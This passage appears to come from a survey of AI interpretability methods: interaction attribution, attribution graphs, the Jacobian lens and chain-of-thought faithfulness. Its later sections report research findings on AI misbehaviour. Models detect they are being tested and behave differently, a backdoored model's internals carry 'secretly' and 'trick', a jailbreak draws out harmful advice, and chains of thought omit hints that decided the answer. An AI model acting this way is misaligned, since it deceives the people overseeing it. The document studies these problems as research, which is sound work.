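A test on a puzzle gives more direct evidence. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. They added that the reader had not yet stretched and might be strained by pulling the lever. The correct answer was that the reader should not pull it, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave that answer only 11.8% of the time. SPEX indicated that words in the sentence about stretching, separately and together, pushed the model towards the wrong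 answer. This was surprising, since the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%. The explanation had correctly predicted whether editing a complete text would raise or lower accuracy, although most of the error remained.

### ProxySPEX and its successors

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a pattern in the terms. If a set of features had a strong term, the smaller sets made by leaving out one feature usually did too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of those smaller sets did. Part of the pattern follows from the Fourier form itself, since even the simple rule *AB* produces terms for *A*, *B* and the pair.

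ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. After a useful split on one word, a tree can split again on a second, so the method is good at building larger combinations from smaller ones. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keeps the strongest. About 200 terms were enough for film reviews and captioned images.

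ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many queries. SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. Total time fell only by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for a larger image model. The texts had at most 512 words, and the number of queries in the tests grew slightly faster than the number of features. At that rate, 1,000 features would take 20,000 to 80,000 queries, so the tenfold saving may not hold for longer texts.

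The method is weak on functions like the lender's check, which has a strong term for the pair but none for either record alone. A first split on *A* or *B* does not improve the predictions, so the trees would be unlikely to try the right two among 1,000 records. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly on functions of this kind, whereas SPEX does not need the terms for smaller groups of inputs.

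ProxySPEX was also applied to training examples, using the results of 300,000 earlier training runs on a set of 50,000 small images. It found near-duplicates whose joint influence was less than the sum of their separate influences.

Work in 2026 has mostly refined the approach. ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), speeds up the calculation after the queries by computing interaction scores directly from the trees. It skips extracting the Fourier terms, which can be very numerous for deep trees. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that measuring interactions is not always worth the extra queries. In a search for the internal parts of a model that matter for mathematics, a method without interactions did about as well with 300 queries as ProxySPEX did with 500, though ProxySPEX normally uses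 5,000 for such a search.

### What masked inputs leave out

The R² figures measure accuracy on random masks, which hide each feature with a probability of one half. Nearly every test version of a 1,000-word review therefore lacks between 450 and 550 words. Real reviews don't have such gaps, and a model's response may depend partly on them. A surrogate can be accurate on these versions but wrong about the original review with one word changed. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by removing only the features that the surrogate ranked as most influential. On long inputs, this changed the model's output more than removing the features chosen by methods that don't account for interactions.

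Random masks can also hide interactions among many inputs. Suppose that a lender's model approves an application only if 20 particular fields are all filled in. A random mask keeps all 20 about once in a million tries, so a test with 10,000 masks would almost certainly never include an approval. The surrogate could leave out the rule and still get a high score. Part of the evidence that large models rely on small combinations may therefore reflect how researchers choose the masks.

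Masking also shows only what happens when a feature is missing, not what would happen if the review said "always" instead of "never". As with a baseline, the choice of placeholder affects the result.

These methods also need a single number as the output. For a classifier, this can be the score for one answer. For generated text, Kang and colleagues measured how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. This probability can fall even if the model would now give the same answer in other words. For a long answer, we also cannot tell from it which statement depended on which part of the input. The tests on DROP and HotpotQA mostly avoided this problem because they prompted the model to answer as briefly as possible.

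The models were small, too. The main text of *ProxySPEX* names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix names one with 3 billion. Mistral Large 4 has more than 100 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter models. SPEX works without access to a model's parameters, and Kang and colleagues also used it on the trolley puzzle with GPT-4o mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. The main obstacle for larger models is the time the queries take. Explaining one answer with 38,000 queries would take more than ten hours if each took one second and they ran one after another.

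A list of 200 terms, some with four or five words each, is much shorter than a list of all possible sets, but *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* both acknowledge that it is still hard to read. Even a complete and accurate list would not explain how the model combines the words. For example, the formula and the small network that compute the lender's check have the same Fourier terms because they give the same output for every mask. Butler and colleagues accordingly describe finding the combinations that matter as a step before studying how the model computes with them.

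## Tracing the computation inside the network

Two models can respond identically to every masked input and still compute their answers differently, as the two versions of the lender's check do. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines this work, called mechanistic interpretability, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The full aim is similar to recovering a program's source code from the version a computer runs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that most research so far addresses only parts of this aim.

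### Neurons with several meanings

Tracing can start with a single neuron, which is one unit of a layer. In the small network for the lender's check, the unit max(0, *A* + *B* − 1) is above zero only if both records list a loan, so "both records are yes" is an accurate label for it. But most neurons in large networks are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things, and a label that fits one of those things is wrong for the others.

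A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three possible topics of a text. Training could give each topic its own pattern of values:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| loans | 1 | 0 |
| spiders | −0.5 | 0.87 |
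| rhymes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer measures how strongly a topic is present by multiplying the two neurons' values by that topic's pattern, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. For a text about loans, the neurons have the values 1 and 0, so the reading for loans is 1. The sum for each of the other topics is −0.5, which becomes a reading of 0. For a text about loans and spiders, the patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and both topics get a reading of about 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three topics occur, the patterns cancel out and every reading is 0.

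The scheme works as long as few topics occur at once, and most texts cover very few of the possible topics. But a value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean spiders or rhymes, so identifying the topic requires looking at both neurons together.

### Extracting internal features

If a network stores concepts as patterns and uses only a few at a time, an algorithm may be able to recover those patterns. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse dictionary, to describe a layer's activity with a much longer list of features, most of which must be zero for each token. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the layer's activity from these features. A transcoder instead learns to predict the output of part of the network from that part's input.

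Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to study language models at Anthropic. These models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) process the information at each position. The transcoder imitates the MLP layers. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

*a*ℓ = JumpReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀ *x*ℓ)

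where *x*ℓ is the list of numbers that the model holds for a token at that layer, *W*ₑₙ꜀ contains learned parameters, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The result, *a*ℓ, says how active each internal feature is. A second set of learned parameters turns these activities into an imitation of the MLP's output. The version that Ameisen and colleagues used is "cross-layer", because an internal feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the imitated outputs of all later ones.

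Training minimises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, plus a penalty for active internal features that keeps the number active for each token small. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest dictionary had 30 million internal features, with an average of 235 active per token.

Training produces internal features without labels, so researchers work out what each one means by looking for what the texts that activate it have in common. The resulting label can be wrong, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for a feature involved in refusing requests, because nobody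 can list every request a chatbot might refuse.

An internal feature can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no internal feature that was active in all twelve. Larger dictionaries of features imitated the model more accurately but made this problem worse.

### From prompt to output

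Ameisen and colleagues use the internal features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output token.

1. They substitute the transcoder for the model's MLP layers. The result is a surrogate that they call the replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt, record where its attention layers moved information, and hold these movements fixed. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation differs from the real output. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the original output for this prompt.
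3. They calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activity of the earlier feature and *w* is the strength of the connection. If a feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5, it contributes 2.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the parts and costs about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
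5. They group internal features with related roles by hand, because a graph can still have hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of connections. They call the groups supernodes.
6. They change the activity of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The third step works because of the second. With attention fixed, the input to each internal feature is a plain sum of contributions, as in the linear model with a billion features. The model's interactions still helped determine which internal features are active and where attention moved information, but the graph takes the attention as given.

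### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". It might have first recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

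The graph indicates that the model did both. Features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely, which Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

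These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then tested the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

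In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the internal features for "California". Then, in the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Substitutes that were not US states also worked in some cases, but had to be activated more strongly.

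An attribution to the input could only have divided the credit among words in the prompt, such as "Dallas" and "capital". It could not have shown the role of Texas, because that word is not in the prompt. The graph therefore explains more of why the model gave its output. It also correctly predicted an output under a condition that nobody could create by editing the prompt.

The experiments are less conclusive about the details. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which is a good safeguard. But their technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects inside that range are bound to match the graph. They consider effects on the model's output the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried several layers and used the one with the greatest effect. The swap shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but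 not how much of the original "Austin" answer came through that step rather than the shortcut.

Arithmetic gives a stricter test because a predicted answer can be checked exactly. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One route used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Another estimated the sum at roughly 92. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. When they suppressed the internal features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, so the division into two routes held up, but the explanation of the last digit did not.

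### How much the graphs leave out

The two papers give several measures of what the method misses, and they don't all concern the same model.

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's | 18-layer research model | 50% |
| Error in imitating the MLP layers (0% would be perfect) | 18-layer research model | 11.5% |
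| Error in imitating the MLP layers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

The 50% figure is for the replacement model without prompt-specific corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. With the corrections, the match is perfect by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms.

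The error terms contribute to the output, but nothing in the graph explains them. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request to write malware in scrambled spelling, and in the graph for that request, almost everything on the scrambled words was error. The graph showed that internal features related to refusal were active, but not what in the request had activated them.

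To compare mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues altered the same internal features in both models. The graph's ranking of the features' influence on one another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of deleting those features from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the two models had changed in similar ways, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Holding attention fixed hides some computations altogether. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose B. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", which was active on the correct answer. It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention layers. The graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has some features for "can't answer" that are active by default,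 and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why these features were inactive.

The researchers roughly estimated the figure of a quarter from prompts they chose to try, so it can't be taken as the success rate for arbitrary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that they published cases where the method succeeded, and that even in these it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

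### Automating the analysis

Outsiders could not repeat these experiments on Claude because its parameters are secret. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that builds the same kind of graph for popular open-weight models. The slowest remaining step was labelling and grouping the parts of one graph by hand, which can take a researcher one or two hours.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole description. Its software groups internal features by what activates them and what they affect, and language models then write and score an explanation of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, the software found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions) that made the model give harmful advice. Altering these groups could change this behaviour.

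Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method in which GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, grouped the features in a graph based on short descriptions of them. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. For 97 of the prompts, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the unnamed state or country. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

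The tests of the groups are important because GPT-5 mini also had the prompt and Gemma's three most likely answers. With Dallas in the prompt, it might have assembled a Texas group from loosely related parts. The 97% is also not comparable with the figure of a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Patel and colleagues chose a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out, and on arithmetic the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

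Automation lets researchers search for explanations that nobody thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated heavily pruned graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, at about 5 cents per graph. Another language model picked out ten, and the researchers found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Internal features for rivers were already active, although the text had not mentioned water, and further sampling produced "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that Gemma was planning ahead, but two in 1,000 is a low yield, and Patel and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses.

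### Reading words the model has not produced

The most important new method of 2026 does not build a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked what a model's internal activity would tend to make it say, whether immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the list of numbers *h*ℓ that the model holds for a token at layer ℓ. A small change in this list changes the numbers in the final layer, *h*_final, for this token and all later ones. The lens averages the rates of change over positions in 1,000 texts:

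*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ℓ

To read a particular *h*ℓ, the method multiplies it by *J*ℓ and then applies the model's usual final step, which turns the resulting numbers into a probability for each token. Because of the averaging, the top-ranked tokens are those that this activity promotes across many contexts, not only the current one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer became "6". They repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions, using randomly chosen substitutes of the same type. The model's most likely answer changed to match the substitute in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in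 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

The pattern for "spider" might already contain part of the pattern for "8", so Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had calculated "8".

The readable patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, but they had a disproportionately large effect on the network's answers. In a test on 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues derived a pattern for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. When they prevented the remainder from altering the readable part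 in later layers, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials.

Other tasks don't use these patterns. After a passage in Spanish, replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between deliberate planning and the brain's automatic control of posture. So the lens can reveal some steps of a model's reasoning but misses much of what produces its text. It also doesn't show which earlier parts of the network produced "spider" or how later ones turned it into 8. It only works for concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

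Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to look for hidden problems in models. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the readings even when the model's text did not mention them. So did "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. Suppressing these patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

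This is a practical use on the kind of model people can access, since most of the study concerns Sonnet 4.5. However, the developer is examining its own products, and a single word is an ambiguous clue. "Manipulation" could appear in a model's readings because the model is about to manipulate someone or because it has detected someone else trying to.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Some objections would apply even if the tools imitated models perfectly. One is that a behaviour may not have a single correct circuit. The lender's check can illustrate this with a network of four units:

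*f* = ½[max(0, *A* + *B*) − 2 max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)] + ½[max(0, *A* − *B*) + max(0, *B* − *A*)]

Suppose the software flags an application if *f* is above ¼. The first bracket counts the yeses and corrects the result if there are two. The second checks whether either record exceeds the other. Each bracket equals 1 if the records disagree and 0 if they agree, so the network gives the right result for all four combinations.

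Deleting the second bracket leaves ½ for records that disagree and 0 for the others, and every decision stays the same. The first bracket is therefore a circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour. By the same test, so is the second, although the two share no units and describe different algorithms. Neither circuit is necessary, because the network can do without either one as long as it keeps the other.

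Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such cases by training small networks on logical functions of this kind and listing every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity. Listing every candidate was possible only because the networks were tiny, so the results don't show how often this happens in a language model. A larger network does have more room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation must be unique, since one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough. The graph meets that standard for the swap from Texas to California, whether or not it is the only possible graph.

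Another objection is that the best circuit may be impossible to find. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible subsets of units, too many to test. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search have no efficient general method if some standard conjectures in computer science are true. Several remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

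These are worst-case results for networks built only from MLP layers. They show that no fast method works on every such network, but a trained network may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that some less demanding searches are feasible, such as finding a circuit that doesn't have to be the smallest. Attribution graphs similarly avoid the hard problem. They rank parts by estimated influence and keep the top ones, so a smaller or better circuit may exist.

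### Guarantees for labels

The label given to an individual part can also change with the set of inputs used to test it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a neuron labeled "lung opacity" might actually respond to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images.

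They treat labelling as a search through a fixed list of concepts for the one that best matches when the neuron is active. If the measure of fit is accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen label falls short of the best one on the list by at most

2 × √( ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n* )

where *k* is the number of concepts and *n* the number of test images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.6 percentage points. To measure stability, Yan and colleagues repeat the search on many random redraws of the test images. They then report a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, instead of a single label that might be wrong.

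The guarantee requires a finite list of concepts and test images drawn independently from the kind of images that matter. If all the test images come from one hospital, the marking could still be mistaken for a symptom. The best label on the list can also describe the neuron poorly. In one of the paper's simulations, a neuron is active for 5% of images and a rare concept is present in 0.1%. The neuron's activity matches the concept's presence or absence in 95.1% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept is usually absent. Yet the concept is present in fewer than 2% of the images that activate the neuron.

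Measuring precision, the share of activating images that contain the concept, would reveal this. But only about 500 of the 10,000 images activate the neuron, so the margin grows to about 21 points. The theory also applies to internal features from sparse dictionaries, although Yan and colleagues focus on image models. Even a correct label describes only when a part is active. Researchers still have to intervene on the part to learn how it affects the output.

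### The dispute over reverse engineering

Researchers disagree about whether these are early difficulties or reasons to change approach. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue for a change in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They say that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that any explanation of such a system in terms of its smallest parts will be too long for people to use. They would start with patterns across the whole network that correspond to properties such as honesty, and study and control those directly. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, which he and his colleagues call representation engineering.

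Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar difficulty. They found that even for simple prompts, a faithful description apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". That is a reason to doubt that a complete description is practical, but the graph for Dallas was useful even though it was incomplete. Meteorologists also explain storms by their parts, but they use fronts and pressure systems rather than molecules. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how large the parts should be. The Jacobian lens is some evidence for Hendrycks and Hiscott on this point, since it gets results on larger models by reading broad patterns without tracing how the network produced them.

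Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was much more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He expected that within five to ten years researchers would be able to check a model for problems somewhat as doctors use a brain scan, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. He was optimistic because the field had moved quickly from ambiguous neurons to internal features and then to circuits. Tools now need less computation and work on other kinds of model, but some of the original gaps remain. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, still holds attention fixed, and each of its graphs explains only one internal feature at one step of producing an image.

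Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind worked on reverse engineering for years, but gave it up as their main goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They now prefer to start from a specific problem, try the simplest method that might work, and judge it by measurable progress on a task. In one of their examples, Anthropic examined Sonnet 4.5 before its release by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, to see whether it would still behave well. Anthropic needed a pattern that represents "this is a test", but didn't need to know how the model produces it.

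Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Two hypotheses about a model, such as that it is honest or that it behaves honestly only while it could be caught, can predict the same behaviour in every available test. Researchers who understood the mechanism could then tell which hypothesis is right. Gao also thinks progress is better than critics claim, and points to networks that OpenAI trained to have simpler circuits.

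The choice between Nanda's aim and Gao's depends largely on what someone wants to establish. An applicant who asks why a model rejected her needs the steps that decided her case, and interventions can confirm those one at a time. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal needs to know that nothing important is missing. Lindsey and colleagues say their method cannot show this. If they found no problem in a model, they would consider that only modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance they would have missed one.

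## Asking the model to explain itself

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons without special tools, but the reply may not be true. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones and carried the 1, the method taught in school. Their graph showed two parallel routes instead, so the reply was plausible but unfaithful.

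Models describe their own reasoning in three ways, and each needs its own test:

| What the model writes | What could make it true | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of thought, which is reasoning text before an answer | The model uses the text to reach the answer, and the text leaves out nothing that decided it | Change the prompt or the text, and compare the effect on the answer with what the reasoning implies |
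| An explanation that a user requests after the answer | The model has information about how it tends to decide, or about what it has just computed | See whether readers of the explanation predict the model's other answers better |
| A report on the model's internal state | The state causes the report | Change the state and see whether the report changes with it |

### Reasoning text before the answer

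Each word of a chain of thought becomes part of the input for the next word, so the text can affect the answer. A lender's chatbot that writes "the register lists a loan but the form does not" can use that sentence when it then writes "flagged". But its layers may have already made "flagged" the likely answer before it wrote the sentence, or something else in the prompt may have tipped the decision. Many researchers overlook these possibilities. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

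Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test in 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes their experiment and repeats it on other models. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular option.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
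4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had switched, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed chain of thought is not necessarily faithful. When further training led models to use hints more often, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

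Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight models, some of them from early 2026, and always hinted at a wrong answer. The models switched to it in 20% to 45% of runs. On average, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the newest models, Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.3% and MiniMax-M2.5 reached 73.1%. The number of active parameters explained almost none of the difference between models. The type of hint mattered more:

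| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

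These rates are not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new experiment, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the standard for an acknowledgement was broader. The standard greatly affects the results. For the main figures, Young used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which counted any mention of certain keywords as an acknowledgement, raised the figure for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Apparently, many chains of thought mentioned the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer.

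Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant who receives only the chatbot's reply may miss a reason that the lender could find in the chain of thought.

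Hints are also an artificial test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this test becomes less informative as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead. Young found that hints still influenced open-weight models in early 2026. Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and found that some models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different line of reasoning for each. Models trained to reason at length did better, but they were not entirely faithful.

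### Tasks that need the text

A chain of thought is more likely to be informative if the model can't do the task without it. Suppose a chatbot has to check whether 1,000 records contain an odd number of yeses. It probably can't do this in a single step, so it keeps a running count in its text, and an error in the count will carry through to the answer. If there are only two records, it can compare them internally, and the text may have no effect on the answer.

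METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps with long or complicated tasks, rather than a narrative of everything the model does. Its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model by reading its reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour.

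A hint gives the model the answer, so the model can follow it without writing out any reasoning. The hint experiments therefore probably test chains of thought where they are least reliable. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites evidence for this from the MonitorBench benchmark. In that benchmark, chains of thought were less informative about a planted cue that mainly affected the final answer than about an added condition that shaped the intermediate steps.

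Researchers can also test whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. According to Young, they found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. For the 1,000 records, a researcher could change the running count halfway through. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't relying on the count.

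Even a text the model needs can be incomplete. The chatbot might need to write out an applicant's debts to add them up, and still count her postcode against her without mentioning it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measured whether people could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. This shows that the text contains a good argument for the answer, but not that the model reached the answer that way.

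Newer models may also depend less on written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the full reasoning text and details of the model's design, so that these outsiders can check whether complex tasks still require the text.

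### Explanations after the answer

If a user asks a model for its reasons after it has answered, the explanation cannot have affected the answer. The model could still explain itself correctly, because the same parameters produce both texts and some of its earlier internal activity remains available. But it could also infer a likely reason from the question and answer, as an outsider would.

The usual test is counterfactual simulatability, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced for language models. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question. The two clerks took the same kind of test when they applied their explanations of the lender's check to other applicants. An explanation should help the reader predict the model's answers to many related questions, and those predictions should match the answers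 the model gives.

Readers can often predict the answer without an explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanation misled readers.

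Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes/no decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. The cases came from real datasets, in pairs that differed in one or two features, such as age. Five other language models acted as the readers. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. Prediction accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

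The gain varied widely around this average. It was 43% for diabetes diagnoses but only 6% for moral dilemmas, and in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

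These gains do not prove that the models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those of other models, so a model that saw only the question and answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the rest may come from the models' access to their own chains of thought, although the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one by default, also had a small advantage.

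A model could have this advantage without observing its own computation. A model that learned in training that age matters for heart disease may use age in its decision and also name age when asked for a reason. The explanation would then be true because what the model learned about age led to both the decision and the explanation.

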